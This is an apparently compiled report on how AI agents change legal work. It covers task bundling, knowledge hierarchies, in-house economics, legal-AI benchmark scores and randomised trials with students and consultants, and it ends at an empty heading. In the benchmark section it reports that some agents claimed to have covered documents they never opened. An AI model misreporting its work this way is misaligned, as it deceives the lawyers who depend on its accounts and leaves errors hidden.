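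In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes unpredictability as one reason tasks stay together in a single job. A client might call about a late payment and turn out to be close to breaching a bank loan. If nobody can tell in advance which calls are simple, passing them back and forth between an AI agent and a lawyer may cost more than it saves. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm gave Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu this reason for keeping human staff on calls that AI could partly handle.

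Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A lawyer who has read a company's emails will probably cross-examine its managers better than one who has read only a summary. Tasks also stay together when it is hard to tell who caused a mistake. If an agent drafts a contract, a lawyer approves it and a clause turns out to be wrong, the client will want to hold somebody responsible, which is simplest if one person was in charge of the whole document.

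By these criteria, weak bundles in law include first-pass document review, extracting renewal dates from leases and checking standard confidentiality agreements against a playbook. A lawyer can specify each task in advance and check the result without knowing much else about the client. *May Your Job Be Messy*, journalist Coy's account of a talk by Garicano, lists a junior lawyer's drafting of a routine contract clause among the tasks AI is already taking over.

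The jobs of a trial lawyer and a general counsel, who heads a company's legal department, are strong bundles. An associate working on an acquisition has some tasks that are strongly bundled and others that are weakly bundled. The firm can give much of the due diligence to an AI agent, but an associate who has read the target company's contracts knows which promises to insist on in the purchase agreement.

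Garicano's evidence comes from outside law. He contrasts bookkeeping clerks, whose job he considers a weak bundle, with accountants, who interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of clerks will fall by 6 per cent and the number of accountants and auditors will grow by 5 per cent over the decade to 2034. A 2013 study had given accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation. But the bureau's figures are forecasts, and licences may protect accountants as much as the way their tasks fit together does.

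Employment of travel agents in the United States is more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom, because customers could easily book flights without them. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the remaining agents moving into luxury travel and charging planning fees. But the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left, and the pay figures for accounting clerks have the same problem.

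The travel agents who remained kept the harder part of the job, but other workers may keep only the easier part. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises Garicano's warning that splitting up jobs could leave "only shells" that many people can fill, which would push down pay. The bundle model predicts whether a task leaves the job, and Autor and Thompson's model predicts what the remaining work is worth.

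Garicano's best-known example of a strong bundle is radiology. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them, yet they remain among the best-paid doctors, and hiring is at record levels. But the Jevons argument predicts the same outcome, so the example doesn't show whether the bundle or the growth in scanning protected the jobs. Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

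AI can make jobs broader as well as narrower. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that decides how to divide a series of tasks among workers. A broad job requires someone with all the skills involved, while narrow jobs require workers to spend time handing work to one another. If AI completes several steps in a row, the worker needs only enough skill to check the final result. One lawyer might then handle research, drafting and filing that three people used to share. Whether jobs become broader or narrower depends on how much skill and time AI removes compared with how much coordination remains.

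Strong bundles may not protect everyone in a firm. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a partner might take contract review back from an associate and do it with an agent, because the partner already knows the client. The associate's job might then disappear.

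### Knowledge hierarchies

A partner and the associates below them form what economists call a knowledge hierarchy, which Garicano modelled in 2000. The associates refer only the problems they can't solve to the partner, but each of these still takes some of the partner's time.

Suppose each associate faces 100 problems a month and solves 80. The partner spends two hours on each of the other 20, or 40 hours per associate. A partner with 160 hours a month can support four associates, who together handle 400 problems. If each associate could solve 90, the partner could support eight.

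Now suppose an agent replaces the associates and solves 80 problems out of 100, as they did. The firm saves four salaries, but the partner still has time for only 80 exceptions a month, so the firm still handles only 400 problems. To handle more, it needs an agent that passes fewer exceptions to the partner.

This assumes that the agent recognises the problems it can't solve. If it presents wrong answers as confidently as right ones, the partner has to check everything. Spending half an hour on each of the 80 apparently solved problems would add another 40 hours per 100 problems and halve the firm's output to 200 a month. Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* describes a similar difficulty. A partner at McCarthy Tétrault, a large Canadian firm, saw a six-hour review completed in one hour, but a reviewer still has to approve such work.

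Garicano and Hubbard argue in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* that partners gained from an earlier change in how offices organised their work. Between 1977 and 1992, earnings inequality among American lawyers rose substantially, and the number of associates per partner changed in a way that suggests coordination had become easier. When each junior takes less time to supervise, the best lawyers can apply their knowledge to more work.

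*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of a knowledge hierarchy to work out who would gain. Ide and Talamàs call AI autonomous if it can do work by itself as well as give advice, which is roughly the difference between an agent and an assistant. Their results depend on whether the AI is autonomous and how much it knows.

If autonomous AI knows about as much as a junior, the most knowledgeable people stop supervising juniors and supervise AI instead. The best juniors move up to supervise the others. The least knowledgeable workers are worse off, both because they compete with AI for routine work and because their new supervisors know less than the old ones did. In a law firm, partners would supervise agents, strong associates would start advising sooner, and weaker associates would earn less.

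If autonomous AI knows as much as a senior, the least knowledgeable workers take their hard questions to it, and some of the less knowledgeable seniors go back to routine work. Ide and Talamàs find that the least and most knowledgeable people both gain. That suggests the losers would be in the middle, such as a senior associate whose main value to the firm was answering juniors' questions.

AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. It competes with the experts who used to give that advice. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so a rule that allowed AI to advise but not to act would reduce both inequality and output. Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, summarizes the results by saying that autonomous agents harm the least skilled. In the original model, though, that applies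 to agents with a junior's knowledge but not to those with a senior's.

In support, Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who work on mergers, conducted by Litera, which sells software to law firms. The survey found that automated document review had let juniors spend more time on clients and legal analysis. They also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve them. Neither finding shows what happened to pay or hiring.

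The model places people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, but an agent may know more statutes than any partner and still overlook a missing file that a new associate would spot. The same agent may therefore resemble a senior lawyer on one matter and a junior on the next. The model also treats each person's knowledge as fixed, so it leaves out how juniors become seniors.

### Doing the work in-house

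A company that often needs the same kind of legal work can buy it from a law firm or do it in-house. In-house work requires a fixed yearly cost, F, for the people, software and oversight, plus a cost for each piece of work. Zhang and colleagues show that, as long as the outside price is higher than the inside cost, in-house work is cheaper when the yearly volume exceeds

F / (outside price − inside cost)

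For example, suppose a law firm charges $4,000 to review a contract. A company could do its own reviews for $300,000 a year plus $1,000 per review, which would save money if it needed more than 100 reviews a year. If AI reduces these costs to $240,000 and $400, the threshold falls to about 67, and more companies will save money by doing their own reviews.

But the law firm can use AI too. If it lowers its price to $2,800, the threshold returns to 100, and at $2,000 it rises to 150. A firm that keeps its savings as profit therefore risks losing work that it might have kept by charging less. Some clients forbid their law firms to use AI on sensitive matters, so the firm has no savings to pass on for those.

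The calculation applies to one kind of work at a time. A company might review its own sales contracts but still pay a law firm for advice on an acquisition. It might also bring work in-house without hiring another lawyer, because its existing lawyers can do more with an agent. The change could therefore be absent from employment figures. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession cites a 2025 survey by Harbor, a legal consultancy, in which 65 per cent of corporate legal departments had intentionally kept work in-house over the previous two years. The result does not show how much work they kept or whether AI was the reason.

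Garicano's "The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization", a paper for the September 2026 conference held by Brookings (2026), addresses the same choice. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, he argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work to their clients. Specialists have this advantage because they can use the same knowledge many times. If mastering an obscure export rule takes $40,000 worth of a lawyer's time, a firm that advises 50 affected clients can recover this by charging each of them $800, but a manufacturer that encounters the rule once would have to bear the whole cost. If an agent could apply the rule reliably for $500, the manufacturer would no longer need to share the cost with the firm's other clients.

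Zhang and colleagues respond that AI also lowers outside suppliers' costs, so work could move in either direction. They work for micro1, which publishes legal AI benchmarks, but this point follows from the formula and does not depend on any system's performance. Work can also move between outside firms. A client might give its routine contracts to a cheaper law firm that uses agents, while the expensive firm keeps the matters on which clients are least sensitive to price.

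Garicano's argument is strongest where a specialist's advantage comes from knowing rules that an agent can look up. But a firm that has negotiated 200 similar deals also knows which terms other companies accepted in private, which a client's agent cannot find out. Specialists in transactions may therefore keep more of their advantage than specialists in published regulations.

### What would have to be measured

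Each model leaves out something that another explains. The elasticity calculation gives total hours but not who works them, and Zhang and colleagues assume the total amount of outsourced work is fixed. If the price of contract review halved, a company might buy three times as many reviews and do all of them in-house. Demand would be highly elastic, but the company's law firm would lose all of that work. To predict the effect on lawyers, researchers would need several measurements for the same kind of work.

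| Prediction | What to measure | Condition for the prediction to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper work gives lawyers more hours | The rise in matters when the price falls by 1% | Above 1% if clients get the full saving, or about 2.3% if a 40% cut in hours lowers the price by only 20% |
| A task leaves a lawyer's job | The cost of briefing the agent, handing work over and checking it | Lower than the saving from using the agent |
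| Agents compete with juniors more than with seniors | The share of problems an agent solves without help, and whether it can act alone | It can act alone and solves about as many as a junior, but fewer than a senior |
| A client brings work in-house | Yearly volume, F, the outside price and the inside cost | Volume exceeds F / (outside price − inside cost) |
| Specialists lose work to their clients | Changes in clients' costs and in specialists' prices | The in-house threshold falls below the client's yearly volume |

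## Tests of how much legal work AI agents can finish

In the knowledge-hierarchy models, whether an agent competes with juniors depends on how many problems it can solve without help. The most direct evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring key. AI systems now do well on benchmarks made of short questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reports in *LegalBench* (2026) that the best score on a large collection of legal reasoning exercises was 88.6 per cent in October 2026. Scores are much lower when an agent has to produce finished work.

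### A change-of-control review

Harvey, the legal AI company, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that the designers broke real client matters into the pieces a firm would give an associate. This produced 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task consists of an instruction of about fifty words, a folder of documents and a description of the work product to deliver.

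One task concerns the purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Commercial contracts often contain a change-of-control clause, which may let the other side cancel or change the terms if the company is sold. In a note, a partner tells the agent to find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight important contracts, along with files that may be irrelevant, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, so the agent has to work out which files matter before it analyses each contract and rates how serious each risk is.

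The scoring key for this task has 57 pass-or-fail criteria, covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents. One of the easier criteria requires the memo to report that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the agent to calculate the total financial exposure and to reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently. Language models grade the work. An agent completes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria, and its all-pass score is the share of tasks it completes. Grupen and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, since either missing risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

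Harvey sells legal agents, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards. But it published most of the tasks, and other organisations now run the tests.

### Scores since May 2026

The best all-pass score was about 7 per cent in May 2026, when Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* put the cost of the top score at roughly $50 a task. In June, *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reported on 12,510 agent runs, in which the strongest standard set-up completed barely one task in eight. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported a best score of 14.2 per cent, and 13 of the 28 models it tested completed no tasks. The best score reached about 25 per cent in October. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with 27.1 per cent, taking 29 minutes and costing $10.55 per task.

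These figures come from different versions of the test. Geng and Liu used the public tasks, while Vals AI uses 120 that Harvey keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Harvey has also removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. A single unsolvable criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so as many as 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible. If all 17 were, and agents now pass 27 per cent of them, the change would have added about four points to the score. Improvements to the testing software may have added more, but most of the rise since May probably reflects better agents.

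The ranking of the leading models is less certain because the top five are within four points of each other, and with 120 tasks, a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about four points. Their costs differ far more. Muse Ember scored 25.0 per cent at 12 cents and six minutes a task, while Muse Spark Open got the same score at $13.63 and four hours a task. Either would cost a firm much less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

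A stricter version gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an error or invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. In the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which Artificial Analysis developed with Harvey, OpenAI's Astra for Law has the best score, 20.8 per cent. OpenAI's general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 15.0 per cent. The check matters most for Muse Spark 1.3, which met 96.0 per cent of individual criteria, more than Astra for Law did, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9 per cent. Grok 4.7 is slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in Vals AI's table, by 18.3 per cent to 16.3, but behind it in the stricter version, by 9.4 per cent to 15.0. In that version, Grok 4.7 averages 0.74 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

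### Why nearly right work fails

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of single criteria and still failed almost three-quarters of its tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36 per cent. In general,

chance of passing the task = (chance of meeting one criterion)^(number of criteria)

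| Chance of meeting one criterion | 9 criteria | 20 criteria | 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 36% | 5% |
| 98% | 83% | 67% | 30% |
| 99% | 91% | 82% | 55% |

Harvey's tasks have about 60 criteria on average. If an agent had a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete only about 10 per cent of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 27 per cent, so its misses are concentrated in some memos, and more memos than expected have none.

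The table also shows how quickly all-pass scores can rise. On a task with 60 criteria, an agent that improves from meeting each criterion 98 per cent of the time to 99 per cent raises its all-pass rate from 30 to 55 per cent. A low all-pass score today is therefore weak evidence that agents will still be unreliable in a year or two.

Geng and Liu found that five kinds of error accounted for about two-thirds of the agents' failures: missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, misused legal rules, documents in the wrong form and incomplete coverage. The mix of errors was similar in all 24 practice areas. Some agents claimed to have covered documents they had never opened. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help.

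Law firms use checklists to catch faults like these in associates' work, and Geng and Liu built something similar for agents. Their system gives the agent a procedure for each type of task and runs programs that recheck its dates, figures and citations before it finishes. With the underlying model unchanged, the number of tasks completed rose from 14 to 42 in one comparison and from 47 to 137 in another. Geng and Liu were testing their own system, and 137 tasks is only about a ninth of the benchmark. But the gain suggests that a firm with good procedures could get more out of an agent than a client who uses the same model without them.

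### Legal research

Agents do better at legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Vals AI built from 413 questions about American law. Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. The agent can search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours. Its answer must meet every criterion for the question (an average of 9.4), and it fails automatically if any link is invalid or does not lead to the authority claimed.

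In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the haulier. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulier stopped paying rent. The haulier has to keep paying because Virginia law treats the arrangement as a finance lease, in which the finance company provides money and is not responsible for the goods. To reach that answer, an agent has to notice details such as the haulier receiving a copy of the purchase agreement before it signed the lease.

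Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 per cent of the questions fully right and earned 85.4 per cent of the points. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a later table that covers about half the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.1 per cent fully right. By mid-August, Claude Opus 5 led with 55.3 per cent fully right and 90.6 per cent of the points. Its share of points is lower than the share of Harvey's criteria that the leading models meet, but it gets far more questions fully right, as one would expect when each question has nine criteria instead of sixty.

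Across all 13 models, agents missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5 per cent of questions. In another 4.3 per cent of runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of a bad link. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Scores also varied by field, with Claude Opus 5 passing 77 per cent of health-law questions but only 41 per cent of family-law questions. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic sign that specialties where agents score well have lost billed hours faster than others.

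Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 to 8.7 per cent without search tools, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. This supports Garicano's argument that specialists will lose some of their advantage in knowing published rules. A client who asks a chatbot with no access to sources will also get much worse answers than the scores with search tools suggest.

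### Tests by companies with a stake

Fewer public results exist for contract review, the task that many firms would most like to delegate. micro1, which employs Zhang and colleagues, built ContractBench with a company called Ivo and RedlineBench with another called Crosby. A redline is a contract marked with proposed changes. micro1 also built LegalReasonBench, which tests long chains of legal reasoning. One of these researchers led the development of all three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that the tests show substantial limits, particularly in contract review that depends on context, and say they would reach the same conclusion from the independent benchmarks alone.

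Context matters because the same clause can be harmless to one client and ruinous to another. A cap on the supplier's liability at the value of the contract may suit a company that buys office chairs, but it would not suit one that buys a part whose failure could stop a factory for a month. A lawyer who has worked for the client for years already knows such facts about its business, but a benchmark has to supply them in the file.

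Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI product called CoCounsel Legal, reports a much more favourable result from its own test. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer an estimated six hours. In one, a client sends its lawyer an antitrust complaint, and the agent has to research the claims and possible defences and write a memo to the client. CoCounsel completed each task in under eight minutes. Experienced lawyers judged its work better than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40 per cent of the tasks.

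The expert's answer was therefore at least as good on more than 60 per cent. Alexander does not give the share of memos that a lawyer could have sent unchanged, which is closer to what Harvey's benchmark measures. Thomson Reuters wrote the tasks, set the standard and makes the product, so someone else needs to repeat the test.

Alexander also describes an error that is harder to catch than an invented case. An agent may state the law correctly and cite a real case, but point to a passage that does not support the statement. A lawyer can find out that a case is invented by looking it up, but has to read the case to catch this error.

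### When delegation saves time

Checking can use up much of the time that an agent saves. Suppose a lawyer needs *T* hours to do a task alone and *R* hours to brief an agent and review its work. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and when it fails, the lawyer throws the work away and starts again. The expected time with the agent is *R* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* only if

*R* < *p* × *T*

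If a task would take a lawyer six hours and an agent succeeds 27 per cent of the time, like the leader on Harvey's benchmark, delegation saves time only if briefing and review take less than about 1.6 hours. The limit rises to 3.3 hours at a 55 per cent success rate and 5.4 hours at 90 per cent. If briefing and review take one hour, the lawyer saves an average of about 40 minutes at 27 per cent and 4.4 hours at 90 per cent, and the agent's own speed has little effect on these savings.

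In practice a lawyer would usually repair a flawed draft instead of discarding it. If repairs take a quarter of the time the whole task would, delegating to an agent with a 27 per cent success rate saves time as long as review takes less than 4.9 hours. So an agent that completes only a quarter of its tasks can still be useful, and the share of individual criteria it meets also matters.

But the lawyer has to find a mistake before fixing it. Anyone can check a date in the Crestview memo against the source contract, but if the agent has missed a change-of-control clause, the memo gives no sign of the omission. The lawyer will find it only by reading the contracts, which was most of the original job.

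A lawyer who reviews an agent's drafts will miss some faults. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the lawyer catches nine out of ten faulty drafts, so that one job in a hundred goes out with a serious error. Suppose also that a lawyer working alone makes such an error in one job in two hundred. If a serious error costs $500,000 on average, using the agent adds $2,500 to the expected loss on each job. On a job that would take a lawyer six hours at $400 an hour, the agent could save at most $2,400. For a lease on which an error would cost $5,000, the extra expected loss is only $25. Firms therefore have reason to delegate repetitive, low-stakes matters first, even if agents are equally reliable on high-stakes ones.

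### Comparisons with human experts

Neither Harvey's benchmark nor Legal Research Bench reports scores for lawyers, so it is unclear how many associates would meet all 57 criteria in the Crestview task, and many might not. When Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers grade the same answers, agreement on individual criteria was only 83.4 per cent. The AI grader's verdicts matched those of the majority of the lawyers 87.4 per cent of the time. If experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even excellent work by a person would sometimes fail.

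Vals AI compared AI with practising lawyers in 2025, using 200 questions on American law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists the systems tested as ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). However, the results did not include the three largest research platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex took part but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one large vendor did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw, the published scores may overrepresent products that did well.

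Law professors preferred AI's answers to their colleagues' in a study led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford. According to Stanford News' *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5 per cent of AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12 per cent of their colleagues'. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors were not just rewarding longer answers.

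The AI systems performed about as well as the best professor in the group. This is strong evidence that AI can explain contract law, even when a question has no single right answer. It is weaker evidence that AI can do client work, because each question came with everything needed to answer it, and an answer could be excellent without being complete.

### Clients, unclear instructions and responsibility

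In Harvey's benchmark, the partner's note and the folder give the agent all the instructions and information it needs. Real assignments are often missing facts. For example, Crestview's buyer might care about only one of the eight contracts because it plans to drop the other products, and an associate would find that out by asking. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, introduces a test of whether models recognise ambiguity and missing information. The AI company Scale and a Singaporean government agency gave 19 models 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law.

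Legal Research Bench includes only questions whose answers lawyers can agree on. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out strategy, negotiation, advising clients and drafting choices. Those tasks are a large part of senior lawyers' work, so high scores on research questions would be more relevant to associates' work than to partners'.

Nobody is responsible for the result of a benchmark task. If an agent overlooks a clause in the Crestview contracts, its score drops, but no buyer loses money and no insurer pays a claim. A lawyer who signs the same memo may decide to read the most important contracts personally, no matter how well the agent has performed before. This extra reading adds to the cost of using an agent, but benchmark scores don't include it.

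The tests also leave out the help a lawyer could give while the agent works. Randomised trials of people working with AI can measure the effect of such help. Harvey's agents work alone from the instruction to the final memo. A lawyer who checked halfway through and noticed that the agent had not opened one of the contracts could turn a failure into a pass with a one-line message.

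## Randomised trials of AI assistance in professional work

A lawyer working with AI may correct its mistakes or fail to notice them, so neither the lawyer's ability nor the AI's benchmark score shows how good their joint work will be. Randomised trials measure the quality of that work directly. Researchers randomly assign access to AI, so a difference in results is unlikely to arise because more capable or enthusiastic people chose to use it.

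### Law students with GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first such trial of legal work, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sixty students at the University of Minnesota Law School did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, some with GPT-4 and some without. The students had several hours of training first, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

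| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 saved time on every task, but even the largest gain in quality was smaller than the difference between a B and a B+. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the students who did worst without it improved most.

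GPT-4 saved all the students about the same amount of time, so the slower ones did not catch up in the same way. Suppose two students would take 60 and 100 minutes on a task without GPT-4, and it saves each of them 20 minutes. The faster student would go from producing about 1.7 times as much per hour as the slower one to producing twice as much. AI can therefore widen the gap in output even when it narrows the gap in quality.

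An earlier experiment with law school exams, reported in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), found a similar effect on quality. GPT-4 greatly helped students at the bottom of the class, while those at the top did worse with it. GPT-4 raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The groups were less well matched than in the later trial, so the results are weaker evidence.

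### A legal research tool and a reasoning model

In autumn 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer kinds of AI for *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). They compared students using no AI, Vincent AI or OpenAI's o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal product that finds relevant legal sources and bases its answers on them. The o1-preview model was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

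The working paper reported on 127 second- and third-year law students, though Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, gives 137 for the published version. Each student had six assignments, two under each condition. Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to the trial's registration (Barry and colleagues, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, 2024). Students reported their own times.

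LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives these results from the working paper:

| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four assignments that improved | 8 to 15% higher | 10 to 28% higher |
| Time, on the five assignments that got faster | 14 to 37% less | 12 to 28% less |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases, in all the work | 3 | 11 |

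The gains in quality were mostly in litigation assignments, and neither tool improved work on the one transactional assignment, a non-disclosure agreement. Work by students who used Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than work by students without AI. In a later Minnesota trial, using AI to synthesise legal materials improved the quality of students' work by 50 to 70 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*.

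Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed, and the only clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a complaint. That model also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments.

Clients can usually tell whether a letter is clear, but not whether the advice in it is right. If AI makes everyone's letters clear, clients will be less able to judge a lawyer by the quality of the writing. Something similar happened in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI raised customers' ratings without reducing how often they had to come back for more help.

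The published version reports that the tools raised productivity, measured as the quality score divided by minutes spent, by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six assignments. If quality rises by 20 per cent and time falls by 25 per cent, productivity rises by 60 per cent (1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6), but a firm saves only 25 per cent of the hours. By this measure, a memo that scores 2 after ten minutes counts as twice as productive as one that scores 6 after an hour, although clients would prefer the second. The time savings are more useful for predicting what happens to lawyers' hours.

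### Real court files and practising lawyers

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) used real cases. When someone ignores a lawsuit, the court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the plaintiff's documents meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend about four minutes on each debt case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

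The AI assistant checks seven requirements and quotes the passage in the file that supports each recommendation. In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed twelve cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement. The largest improvement came in checking the balance on the debt, which involves searching many pages for one fact. Students with the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors on that check.

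The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six, but only by one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. For example, unaided students were right about the date of the last payment and the legal deadline in 78 per cent of cases, the assistant alone in 87 per cent, and students using the assistant in 88 per cent. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

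The quotations probably helped because they made recommendations quick to check. Worledge and colleagues cite another trial, with 206 law students, in which AI that highlighted the important passages in a complaint cut task time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time. Tools that show users the supporting evidence may therefore save more time than tools that only produce well-written text.

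Evidence from practising lawyers is thinner. Worledge and colleagues mention a test in which four software lawyers saved substantial time checking the licences on datasets, but the test did not measure how their accuracy changed. Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers judgement* (2026) reports on LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* (2026), a survey of 873 British legal professionals. In the survey, 58 per cent said that AI helped them work faster, as did 65 per cent of those who used paid legal AI.

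But people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. Rinehart describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced software developers believed that AI had cut the time they spent on tasks by 20 per cent, when it had increased that time by 19 per cent.

### Consultants

The best-known trial with professionals took place at Boston Consulting Group, where 758 consultants did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results, which first appeared in 2023 and in final form in March 2026. On product development and marketing tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more subtasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Those who scored in the bottom half of an initial assessment improved by 31 per cent, and those in the top half by 11 per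 cent.

The researchers also chose a case that was too hard for GPT-4. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes, which GPT-4 missed. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent got the right answer, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who used GPT-4 after receiving a short guide to writing prompts. Many consultants got the wrong answer because they trusted GPT-4's analysis.

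Current models might well solve that case. But as errors become rarer, people may check less carefully, so better models will not necessarily help consultants catch the errors that remain.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 models of different ages and sizes with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of whom came from an online recruitment platform. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if the work scored at least 5 out of 7. Access to AI raised base earnings per minute by 81 per cent and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent.

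On analytical and writing tasks, people with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without AI and more than 6 for the best models working alone. People with AI improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse.

A raw draft from one of the best models would usually have earned the bonus, so participants had a good reason to submit it unchanged. They may have lacked the skill to tell that it was better than their own revision, or to instruct the model well enough to get a draft that good. If the same happened in consulting firms, an average consultant would add little to such tasks, while one who could recognise an excellent draft and leave it alone would be worth more.

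AI helped much less with multi-step tasks that needed other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools. An agent could do many of those steps itself, so this result is a poor guide to how much professionals gain from agents.

### Accountants

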